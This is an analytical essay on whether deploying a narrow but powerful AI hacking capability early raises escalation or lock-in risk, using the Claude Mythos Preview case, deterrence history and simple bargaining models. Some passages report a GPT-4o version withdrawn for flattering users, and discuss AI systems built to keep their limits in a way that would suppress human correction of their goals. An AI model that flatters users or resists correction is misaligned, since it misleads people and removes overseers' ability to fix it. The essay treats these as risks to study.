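# Whether deploying a narrow but powerful AI capability early raises the risk of escalation or lock-in

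## What early deployment, escalation and lock-in mean

A company or state that builds artificial intelligence sometimes gets well ahead of its rivals at one kind of task. It can use the ability at once, share it with a few chosen users, or hold it back. If it uses the ability early, rivals may respond by arming faster or even attacking, which is escalation. The early choice may also become too hard to undo, which is lock-in. People disagree about whether early use increases either risk, partly because software differs from most earlier weapons. Its owner can copy it at almost no cost and change it overnight, and a rival may have something similar within months.

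In hacking, for example, a developer, or the state behind it, might have a system that finds flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them, some months before its nearest rivals do. Something close to this happened in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

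Those are a company's figures for its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute also judged the model a step up from earlier ones. When the institute's testers gave it network access and directed it to attack vulnerable networks, it carried out multi-stage attacks. It could not reliably break into well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

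Rivals soon narrowed the gap, at least on one part of the skill. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, which summarises press coverage from June 2026, cites security researchers who thought a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI was as good as the latest American ones at finding security bugs. Finding a bug is easier than exploiting it, so even if the researchers were right, the whole gap may not have closed. The lag is the time between the first actor gaining a capability and a rival gaining its equal. The time between two announcements doesn't measure this, because Anthropic had its model before announcing it.

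### Narrow capabilities in general models

A narrow capability is a strong ability in one domain, whether the system that has it is narrow or general. Older writing applied "narrow" to the system itself. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, used "narrow AI" to mean programs like AlphaGo, which could beat the best human players at the board game Go but do nothing else. He placed such programs at one end of a continuum and a superintelligent general system at the other.

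Mythos Preview is hard to place on that scale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a general-purpose model whose strength in security comes from its broader skill with software. Its ability to hack emerged as Carlini and colleagues improved its coding, reasoning and autonomy, without explicitly training it to hack. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), observes that general systems are taking over functions that once belonged to specialised ones, and uses the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary ability in a few areas.

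This blurring makes it harder to decide whether to deploy. An army can shelve a target-recognition program without losing any other capability. The owner of a general model cannot as easily sell its coding skill while withholding its hacking skill because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

A narrow lead is also hard for rivals to interpret. Pruet and colleagues note that gains in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, and that if this continues, whoever passes one threshold first will pass many first. A government that accepts this will see a lead in hacking as a sign of a lead in much else. The reports about Zhipu suggest a looser connection, since researchers thought its model was still behind the American ones at other tasks. How alarming a rival finds a narrow lead depends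 a good deal on which pattern it expects.

### From building to military use

Deployment means putting a capability to real use, either directly or through chosen users. Building and testing it do not count, though outsiders may still react to them.

A capability can be built in secret. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see from outside what a small data centre has produced. At this stage the builder has spent money but has no obligation to give anyone continued access. More people learn about the capability once testing begins. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly searchable data store. The company then confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of early-access customers, according to *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026).

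Testing and use are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes heavy use of the model inside the company for coding and generating data. That counts as deploying the model, but not as deploying its ability to attack other people's software.

A restricted release gives access only to selected users, usually defenders. Anthropic's version, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations. By June the company was adding about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Every rival learns from such an announcement that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is. But the partners reach the model through online services and do not hold a copy, so the developer can still cut them off.

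People use "open release" to mean either selling anyone online access to a model or publishing open weights, the model's parameters in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. A company can stop selling access, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

Military use of a capability may reveal little until an attack, after which the victim can study the traces, learn something about the attacker's tools and repair the flaw they exploited. Military use also depends on commanders, training and doctrine, which take longer to change than software. Horowitz stresses that such organisational choices usually matter more than the invention. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first valued it for planes that could spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield. An armed service can therefore field a capability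 early and still gain little from it.

### Forms of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a rivalry, ranging from faster arming to armed attack. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the American research institute RAND, adds that at least one party must think the rise crosses a significant threshold. It focuses on military force but notes that arms races and trade disputes can escalate too.

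Because each side judges thresholds for itself, a state can escalate without meaning to. The RAND researchers call it inadvertent escalation when one side deliberately takes a step it considers harmless but the other considers hostile. Releasing a hacking system to defenders could have this effect, since outsiders cannot be sure the users will only repair the flaws they find. This would be a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

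The rival may respond by arming faster. In the hacking example, its government pays domestic laboratories to build an equally powerful system and shortens their safety tests to save time. Poison gas in the First World War is a historical parallel. Germany's first use was a large escalation. The Allies then made similar attacks, but *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that neither side regarded this reply as much of a further escalation.

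A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In this case, the rival sabotages the leader's data centres before the lead can grow. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike if it believes it has time to respond, and that fear of an opponent's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive. A short lag should therefore reduce this danger, provided the rival knows the lag is short.

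A pre-emptive attack is one launched in the belief that the other side is about to attack. The rival might find foreign code in the controls of its power grid, conclude that an attack is hours away and strike first. Secret software flaws may add to the pressure because they can be patched at any time. In April 2026, over 99 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, but each patch makes a flaw useless to any attacker who has also found it. A state that holds such flaws has a reason to use them while they work, and its opponent knows this. The RAND researchers describe a comparable "use-or-lose" pressure on new nuclear powers whose weapons might not survive a first strike.

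Accidental escalation starts with a mistake, such as a crew bombing the wrong target. In the hacking example, an operator points the system at a practice network, but it spreads into a foreign hospital. However, *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the website of MIT's Center for International Studies, finds few historical conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. An accident with a hacking system would more plausibly worsen a crisis, and governments would then decide whether to fight.

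### Sources of lock-in

Path dependence means that early choices affect which later choices are available or easy to make. Lock-in is the strong form, in which an actor cannot leave the chosen course, or can leave only by giving up more than it is willing to. One cause of lock-in is increasing returns, where a course becomes more beneficial as more people follow it, but AI deployment can produce lock-in in several ways.

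The most familiar form of lock-in is an organisation's own dependence on a system. For example, a bank might hand its code checking to the hacking system and lay off its human reviewers. If the supplier raises the price two years later, the bank will no longer employ anyone who could do the work without the system.

Rivals' reactions can also make early deployment hard to reverse. Once a foreign government sets up a programme to match the leader, the programme has a budget and staff who want it to continue, even if the leader withdraws its own system. Retaliation can become entrenched in the same way. In August 2026, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials were drafting sanctions and trade restrictions against American AI firms in case the US government moved first. These were only options, but if both governments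 had acted, each would have had reason to wait for the other to lift its measures first.

Political commitment works through reputation. President Trump, discussing tighter controls on AI that summer, said he did not want restrictions under which "we come in second to China". Such a remark isn't legally binding, but a leader who has defined success as being first will find it awkward to withdraw a system that keeps the country ahead, even on good evidence that it is dangerous.

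The source of lock-in that is hardest to reverse is the spread of a capability, because nobody can recall the copies. In late March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published nearly 2,000 source files of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to a Chinese commentary quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic could take the files down but could not delete the copies people had already made. The files did not contain a model's weights, and a leak of weights would give others the capability itself. Capabilities can also spread without a leak through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Distillation requires only enough access to collect those outputs.

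An actor can therefore undo a step for itself but not for everyone else. If the developer publishes the weights of its hacking system in January, regrets it and returns to selling supervised access in February, its own business will be much as it was, but hospitals and water companies will have to defend themselves against attacks using the copies made in the meantime. Some permanent effects are welcome. For example, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026, and withdrawing the model would not undo the repairs.

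The same release can also lower the risk of escalation while raising the risk of lock-in, or the reverse. Open weights might weaken a rival's motive for a preventive attack, because the rival gets the capability too, but they make the capability's spread permanent. A tightly restricted release keeps more of the developer's options open but denies the rival the capability, so the motive to attack may remain.

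### Deployment and existence

A rival may react to the use of a capability or simply to the news that it exists. If the rival would have reacted the same way to a system that stayed in the laboratory, early deployment did not cause the reaction.

The effects of releasing a model are easy to confuse with the effects of news that it exists. Fortune reported the Anthropic leak on 26 March 2026, and Sharecast News (2026) recorded a sharp fall in American cybersecurity shares the next day. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) also links a fall to the March report. Anthropic did not announce Project Glasswing until 7 April, so investors had reacted while the model was still in testing. Anyone who dated the alarm from April would have attributed this earlier reaction to the release, although the sellers may have been anticipating a release,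 and share prices are a poor guide to what governments will do.

The effect of deployment is the difference between how a rival behaves when the leader deploys a capability and how it behaves when the leader has the same capability but holds back. To isolate that effect, the rival must know about the capability in both cases. The comparison is harder when the rival learns of the capability through its deployment. If the capability would otherwise have stayed secret, disclosure is one of the effects of deploying it, but if it would have leaked anyway, deployment only changed when the rival found out. Pruet and colleagues regard the question of when revealing a clandestine capability is stabilising as difficult. Holding back may also fail to reassure a rival, since the rival cannot easily check that the leader is not using the system in secret.

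Chinese reactions to Mythos combine several of these elements. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations writes that the breakthrough and the concentration of power in a few technology companies may intensify geopolitical competition. Both would exist even if Anthropic had given the model to no one. The officials in The Next Web's account feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon, which is largely a fear about its capabilities. They also resented Anthropic's refusal to let China have it even for ordinary purposes. A different form of release might have avoided that complaint, which is about the terms of access.

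The distinction also matters for lock-in, because only some sources of lock-in require deployment. An organisation has to use a system before it can depend on it. But a rival can start a programme because of a rumour, a government can promise to stay ahead before it has fielded anything, and thieves can copy the weights of a model that its developer never released.

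## The strategic arguments for deploying early and for holding back

People who favour deploying a capability early argue that users learn a system only by using it, that a known capability can deter an enemy, that gradual exposure gives others time to adapt, and that rivals who know each other's capabilities are less likely to misjudge one another. People who favour holding back reply that new users make the most mistakes, that rushing leaves less time for testing, that displaying a capability alarms rivals, and that every use shows an opponent something to copy or block. Much of this writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, and only some of it applies to a lead in a single field such as hacking.

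### Learning by use and the cost of haste

People need to practise with a weapon to get its full value. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, concludes that a weapon kept too secret for practice will probably disappoint when its owner needs it, and that a wholly secret one might not work at all in its first battle. Secrecy also hampers planning. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, report that many participants in classified American war games lack clearance for the most secret programmes. The organisers ask them to trust that such capabilities exist and will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know a system only in this form will struggle to plan around it.

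A hacking team can practise on copies of real networks for months without touching anyone else's. Such practice can't reproduce an enemy who adapts or a network that nobody has fully mapped, so armed forces can learn some things only through real use. But Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, writing for RAND in 2018, argued that the first period of use is the most error-prone. If so, a user learns fastest when it is most likely to make mistakes. Those mistakes delay a team working on a test network, but may start a crisis if the team makes them on a rival's power grid.

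Competition can make the early period worse. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of essays, contains differing views on how speed affects safety. In his essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers will cut testing because it takes time and coming first brings rewards. He points out that outside testers of new models now get between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also stated in their safety policies at the time that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

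Brundage accepts that testing has become shorter partly because companies have become better at it, but he thinks that if this were the only reason, they would have fixed more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. A few faulty commercial products are weak evidence about how an army would behave, although Brundage expects armies to get most of their advanced AI from the same companies.

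His argument is also about haste, which is different from deploying early. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can test for six months and still deploy first, but a developer three weeks ahead cannot. A short lead is less frightening to rivals, but it may also make careful testing harder for the leader.

### Time for others to adapt

Supporters of gradual exposure argue that several modest releases are safer than one big one, because societies adjust to new technology by living with it and a sudden large change leaves them no time to do so. OpenAI has defended releasing its models in stages for this reason. In military affairs, the political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks it would help if a defender had time to rebuild its forces around a new threat or to use the same AI in its own defence. He also finds it plausible that faster progress would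 cause more panicked responses.

Whether exposure helps depends on who gets the system first. If attackers and defenders receive a hacking model at the same time, a criminal can start using it that day, but a hospital may need months to repair its software. Brundage expects a period in which only the most capable models give much help to malicious users. He wants common standards for testing and releasing models, to lengthen this period while societies become more resilient. He thinks restriction would provide the time that supporters of gradual exposure hope to get from release. Project Glasswing tries to combine the two approaches by giving defenders access first.

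Gradual release may keep the risk of escalation low without reducing the risk of lock-in. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a slightly stronger hacking model every three months. Any single release might not alarm a foreign government. After two years, users will have had more time to prepare than if the developer had published the strongest model at once, but the developer will be just as unable to withdraw it.

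### Clarity about who has what

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that a fast path to AGI could be safer than a slow one. Governments tend to assume the worst about what they cannot see, and AI progress is hard to see. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another. Kreps concludes that the leading powers should move through the uncertain period quickly, and openly enough for others to follow their progress. She cites as a warning the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

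Hidden capabilities can cause misjudgement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its opponent has already broken into its systems. Both sides may then expect to win, which is a cause of war in bargaining theory.

But Brundage takes a different lesson from the Cold War. He notes that the superpowers reached a fairly stable relationship only after years of working out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, talking to each other's militaries and agreeing on confidence-building measures. They did this learning during the years that Kreps would shorten. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, before governments had done any of this.

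Kreps's conclusion depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe things like published test results and how much computing power a developer uses. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses this information while its rival hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. If so, racing might shorten the uncertain period but leave governments less able to see each other's progress during it.

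Kreps's argument is weaker still for a narrow capability. She hopes that AGI would help leaders forecast how a rival will interpret a blockade or a troop movement. A hacking system gives no such help, and she lists machine-driven cyberattacks among the uses of AI that already add to the confusion. Her argument does support disclosing a narrow capability, but a developer can do that without deploying it, by publishing what the system did in tests and giving nobody access to it.

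### When showing a capability destroys it

A weapon cannot deter a rival who has never heard of it. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but has not yet told the Americans. States can solve this problem for most weapons by revealing them, because a tank or a missile still works after the enemy learns about it. Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy understands them.

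In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even some of the ability. The owner of a capability that rivals can counter once they know about it can stay silent, which preserves it for war but deters nobody. The owner can also claim to have it without proof, but a rival may dismiss the claim as a bluff. Demonstrating the capability will convince the rival but may also help it work out a defence.

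Green and Long write in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal such a capability if it could be duplicated, so that they would not lose their only means of doing the job, or if it is doubtful whether the adversary could produce countermeasures.

Two cases from the 1980s illustrate the conditions. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses easily, and the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it could intercept Soviet air-defence radio. It had other ways of listening, the Soviets would have found new procedures expensive, and the disclosure showed that the Soviets had lied. Both cases fit the conditions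 well, but Green and Long chose them as illustrations, and nobody can count the programmes that are still secret.

A government can also try to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes recommends this, and the United States seems to have managed it with stealth aircraft. Green and Long describe a deception campaign in the 1980s that let the Soviets know stealth was real but fed them false technical details. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, which suggests the technical details stayed secret after the Soviets learned that the aircraft existed. This doesn't show that stealth deterred the Soviets, and Green and Long say only that stealth may have strengthened deterrence.

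An AI hacking system can threaten a rival both with a stock of secret software flaws and with its ability to find new ones. Once a demonstration leads the rival to repair a flaw, that flaw is no longer a threat, but the system is still a threat if it can soon find another. To defend against this, the rival would have to repair its software faster than the system could find new flaws, which is a much slower and less certain defence than fixing one program.

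Deterrence of this second kind can therefore survive a demonstration, though probably not for long. Once the rival has a comparable system, it can search its own software for the same flaws and fix them before the leader can exploit them. The threat is also vaguer than that of a missile strike. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's view that deterrence is the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so it fails if any is missing. A rival may believe that the leader can break into its networks and still doubt that the damage would be severe, or that the leader would risk retaliation by causing it.

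The same demonstration can also frighten a rival that had no plan to attack. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, points out that threats of military retaliation require an ability to attack, which may create a security dilemma. Brundage fears that a government that thinks its rival is close to an unstoppable cyber weapon may feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information. Some strategists want to provoke a milder reaction. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that one purpose of disclosure is to provoke competitors into spending money on defences against a capability they only partly understand. This may wear a competitor down, but it also makes the competitor arm faster.

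### Nuclear deterrence and the value of a lead

How much a rival should fear depends on what the leader could do with its advantage. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters invasion because it could destroy some of the invader's cities even after being attacked. North Korea is far smaller and poorer than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To avoid retaliation, a country with superior AI would have to disarm its rival in a single strike or build an almost perfect defence.

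A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so Fearon doubts that an AI could reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys. Hacking the defender's command systems would disable them only temporarily, and the defender could disconnect more of them from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or release them from undersea drones.

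If Fearon is right, a lead in a narrow field gives little power to conquer a nuclear rival. The leader then loses less by waiting to test its system, and the rival has less reason to attack preventively if the leader deploys early. His argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not rule out fights over territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. Fearon thinks that if one side could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its opponent's military communications, its conventional forces might gain a great deal in the short run, though he does not know whether this is realistic. He suggests that if both sides could hack well, each might lose confidence in its own complicated plans and become slightly more reluctant to start a war.

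Governments may not accept this reasoning. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mueller agrees that leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual state of the technology, but he doubts that China would necessarily want to attack the leading country. It might let American companies do the expensive early work, get the results through espionage and hope to use them better. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell what its AI can do, though he thinks companies looking for investors will tend to exaggerate.

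### Is it an arms race?

The phrase "arms race" encourages the beliefs that worry Mueller, because it implies that whoever hesitates will lose. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, disputes the phrase in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that military competition over it does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. But countries may well be racing to adopt AI across their industries, which he compares with the industrial revolution, when early adopters pulled far ahead. Output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia.

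That comparison makes any single early deployment look less important, since Britain and Germany gained their advantage over decades and across whole economies. Scharre still sees danger in the perception of a race, even if it is inaccurate, because it could lead governments to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems whose accidents cause unintended escalation.

His objection applies better to AI in general than to a hacking system, which a government can aim at a particular enemy. Two states could be in something like an arms race in hacking even though no such race exists in AI as a whole. Rendall and colleagues found in 2026 that talk of an AI race had taken hold in the United States, but China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

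### Which reassurances could a rival check?

A leader in AI that wants to deploy without provoking an attack could try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince others that it would not use a large AI lead to threaten their survival. This kind of restraint would still let the leader deploy the system for other purposes. The paper concerns AI far more powerful than a hacking tool, so reassuring rivals would be harder than it would be with a lead in a narrow capability.

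A leader's promise not to exploit a future advantage may fail to convince its rival for two reasons. The advantage could make the leader so strong that penalties which now look heavy would no longer matter to it. Its government could also change, or the same people could become more ambitious once domination was possible. In Patell and Guest's basic model, an aggressive leader gains an amount V by exploiting its advantage and incurs a penalty m for breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help in the model, because the money is gone whatever the leader does later, and an aggressive leader would also spend it to stop its rival from attacking first.

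Some of Patell and Guest's proposals are easy to observe from abroad. A rival can read a new American law, see who holds senior military posts and check whether the published rules for an AI model require it to respect other countries' sovereignty, but it cannot easily see whether anyone obeys the law or the rules. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the decision to use force. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and end within hours, so a similar law might not cover it. They would also stop the defence secretary from limiting reports on secret AI weapons to a handful of people in Congress. More Americans would then know about the weapons, but a foreign government would still have to trust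 them to object.

Limits built into the AI would restrict the leader more but are much harder to check. The rival would need to know that the models it knew about could not or would not help with an attack, and that no secret models existed. Patell and Guest consider both extremely difficult to establish. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo training that makes it refuse requests, so an inspection would show only how the model behaved that day. Ruling out secret models might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Special chips could enforce some limits, but may take several years to develop.

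Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, see the same difficulty in arms control for AI generally. Military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look closely enough to learn industrial and military secrets in order to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies make military systems recognisable to outsiders, for example by running them on distinct hardware.

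Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative schemes:

- **Escrow:** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise.
- **Active shields:** Weapons would have built-in limits, such as firing only after an enemy attack or failing to work inside a rival's airspace.
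- **Automatic degradation:** A first strike would trigger a mechanism that damaged the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres.

Escrow is probably the easiest of the three to verify, because inspectors could visit the buildings and count the chips. They would still need to know how many chips remained in America, and an aggressive government might take the escrowed chips back by force. For active shields, a limit on where a weapon works is easier to verify than a rule that it may fire only after an attack, because the weapon has to detect only its location, not determine who started a war. The rival would still have to confirm that nobody could remove the limit and that most of the arsenal had one. Automatic degradation needs a trigger that neither side can fake.

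These schemes work poorly for hacking models. An inspector can examine a lock on a missile, but the owner of a hacking model can copy the model to another data centre and remove the limits from the copy. Removing the model's ability to attack would also weaken its ability to defend.

Patell and Guest think partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will be the one to get it. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise of restraint has to hold only until then. A short lead therefore makes the promise easier to believe, but a lead of a few months would end before anyone had designed new chips or negotiated inspections. The leader would then have to rely mainly on diplomacy, public commitments and the terms on which it gave others access.

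The strongest guarantees also have a drawback, because they reassure rivals by making it impossible for the leader to change its mind. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that would help to build successors only if the successors kept the same limits. They warn that such a mechanism could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles just as firmly as respect for sovereignty, and that it would probably suppress people's ability to correct the systems' goals. A government that adopted it to avoid a preventive attack would be accepting lock-in.

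## Formal models of haste and attack

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to make a bargain that leaves each better off than fighting. Formal models are meant to show when such bargains fail, and when a government would rather rush out a dangerous system than wait. Their numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure how much a lead in hacking is worth. But the models can show whether a longer lead, a more hostile rival or a safer system makes conflict more likely.

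### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states fight for two main reasons. The first is that each state knows more about its own strength and resolve than its opponent does, and has an incentive to mislead. The second is that a state may be unable to convince its opponent that it will keep to a bargain later. In 2006, Robert Powell extended the second argument and showed that a large, fast shift in power can make bargaining break down.

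Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that AI raises both problems. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run in them. Nobody could punish a dominant country for breaking its promises, as Patell and Guest also argue.

A simplified, invented example shows how an expected loss of power can make war rational. States A and B divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. A could win a share p1 by fighting today. B is about to gain a lead lasting N periods, during which A will be able to hold only a smaller share, p2. A would lose c by going to war, and the war would fix the shares until B's lead would have ended.

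If the state attacks now, it gets p1 in this period and in each of the N periods that follow, minus the cost of the war. This comes to (N+1)p1 − c. If it stays at peace, the most its rival can offer today is everything, which is worth 1, and afterwards it gets p2 in each of N periods. This comes to 1 + Np2. The state therefore attacks, even if its rival offers it everything today, when

N(p1 − p2) > 1 − p1 + c.

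The left side is what the state loses by falling behind. The right side is the most that its rival can add to the state's share today, plus the cost of the war. With p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the right side is 0.6. A one-period lead makes the left side 0.3, so a bargain can prevent the war, but a four-period lead makes it 1.2, which is more than any bargain can offset.

| Length of the rival's lead | Value of attacking now | Value of peace if the rival concedes everything today |
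|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 periods | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 periods | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both states would do better if the rival could make a binding promise not to use its four-period lead. The weaker state would then get 0.5 in each of the five periods, or 2.5 in total, more than the 2.4 it gets from war. But once the rival is ahead, it can take 0.8 in each period instead of 0.5, and nothing in the model makes it keep its word. Patell and Guest's proposals for restraint are meant to make such a promise binding.

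Even a short lead can provoke an attack if the rival makes no concession. If the rival is about to lead for one period and offers nothing extra, the weaker state gets 0.5 today and 0.2 tomorrow, which together are less than the 0.9 it gets from attacking. To prevent the attack, the rival has to raise the weaker state's share today to at least 0.7. With a hacking system, the concession might be early access to repairs or to the system's harmless uses. Chinese officials resented being refused Mythos, which suggests that such an offer might have had some value.

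The size of the shift matters as much as its length. If the lead reduced the weaker state's share only from 0.5 to 0.45, peace would be possible without any concession if the lead lasted up to two periods, and with some concession if it lasted up to twelve. The cost of war matters too. If war cost 10 instead of 0.1, as it might between nuclear powers, a bargain could prevent an attack even when the lead reduced the share to 0.2, as long as the lead lasted no more than 35 periods.

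All of this assumes that the weaker state knows how long the lead will last. If it expects the lead to last four periods when it will last only one, it may attack over a disadvantage that would soon have disappeared. It also has to attack before the balance shifts, while it can still win half. News that a rival will soon deploy a system may be more dangerous than the deployment itself, because by then the weaker state may have missed its best chance.

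### A lead that is about to end

The leader also expects to become weaker as its rivals catch up. Suppose it is in the last period of its lead and could win 0.8 by fighting, but will hold only 0.5 from the next period onwards. If a war now would fix the shares for M further periods, then by the same reasoning the leader attacks when 0.3M is greater than 0.3, even if its rival concedes everything today, so a war that fixes the shares for just over one further period is enough.

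The length of the lead does not appear in this condition. A short lag therefore makes a rival less likely to attack but does not restrain the leader, which may feel it must use its advantage before it fades. How long the gains would last matters much more. Hacking a rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, as Fearon notes, so a leader in hacking may have little to gain permanently. A leader that could seize territory while those systems were down would have more to gain.

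A fading lead can also give a system's owner a reason to skip testing. Suppose the system could force one concession, worth 1, from a rival, but only while its owner is ahead. Testing takes four months. Without it, there is a 0.2 chance of an accident that would set the owner back by 3, an expected loss of 0.6. With a six-month lead, the owner tests first and still gets the full 1. With a two-month lead, testing would use up the whole lead and leave the owner with nothing, while deploying at once has an expected value of 0.4, so the owner deploys without testing.

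This temptation depends on a gain that disappears when the rival catches up. Threats and surprise attacks offer such a gain. Repairing one's own software does not seem to, since a repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who else has the system. But defenders also have reason to hurry, because repairs help most if they are in place before attackers have an equal tool.

### Cutting corners to win a race

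Escalation can take forms other than armed attack, and governments may endanger each other simply by hurrying. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between two states for a technology that could harm both of them, for instance by worsening a crisis or spreading out of control. Each state must decide whether to deploy the technology before learning how to reduce the danger. The lagging state's choice depends largely on how hostile the two states are and how far behind it is.

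A much simpler version of the laggard's choice shows why. Winning is worth 0 to the laggard, a disaster is worth −1, and losing to the other state is worth −e. The number e measures enmity. Between allies it is close to 0, because neither much minds the other winning, and between bitter enemies it is close to 1. If the laggard waits, it will certainly lose. If it deploys a risky version now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise loses. Some algebra shows that it gambles when

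e > d / (w + d).

Suppose that e is 0.6 and the risky version causes a disaster one time in five. A capable laggard, with a 0.3 chance of winning, deploys it because e is above the laggard's threshold of 0.4. A weak laggard, with a 0.05 chance, waits because its threshold is 0.8. The dangerous laggard is one that is capable enough to win but unable to do so safely.

If that laggard catches up, it may become more careful. Suppose that waiting now gives it an even chance of winning without an accident, which is worth −0.3. Deploying the risky version is worth less, at −0.38, even if the chance of winning by deploying it has risen to 0.5. Likewise, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls when a hostile and capable laggard draws level. When the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so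 a close race is more dangerous in those cases.

Making a technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In the example, the weak laggard waits when the risk of disaster is 0.2. If engineers reduce the risk to 0.05, deploying becomes worthwhile for any e above 0.5, so the laggard deploys, and the chance that it causes a disaster rises from zero to 5 per cent. Economists call this tendency to take more risks when each one becomes smaller risk compensation. It matters most when states are holding back the riskiest versions because of the danger. If they would have deployed anyway, a safety improvement only lowers the risk. A developer that shares better safety methods for hacking systems could therefore lead a cautious government to start using one, although a large enough improvement would still leave everyone safer.

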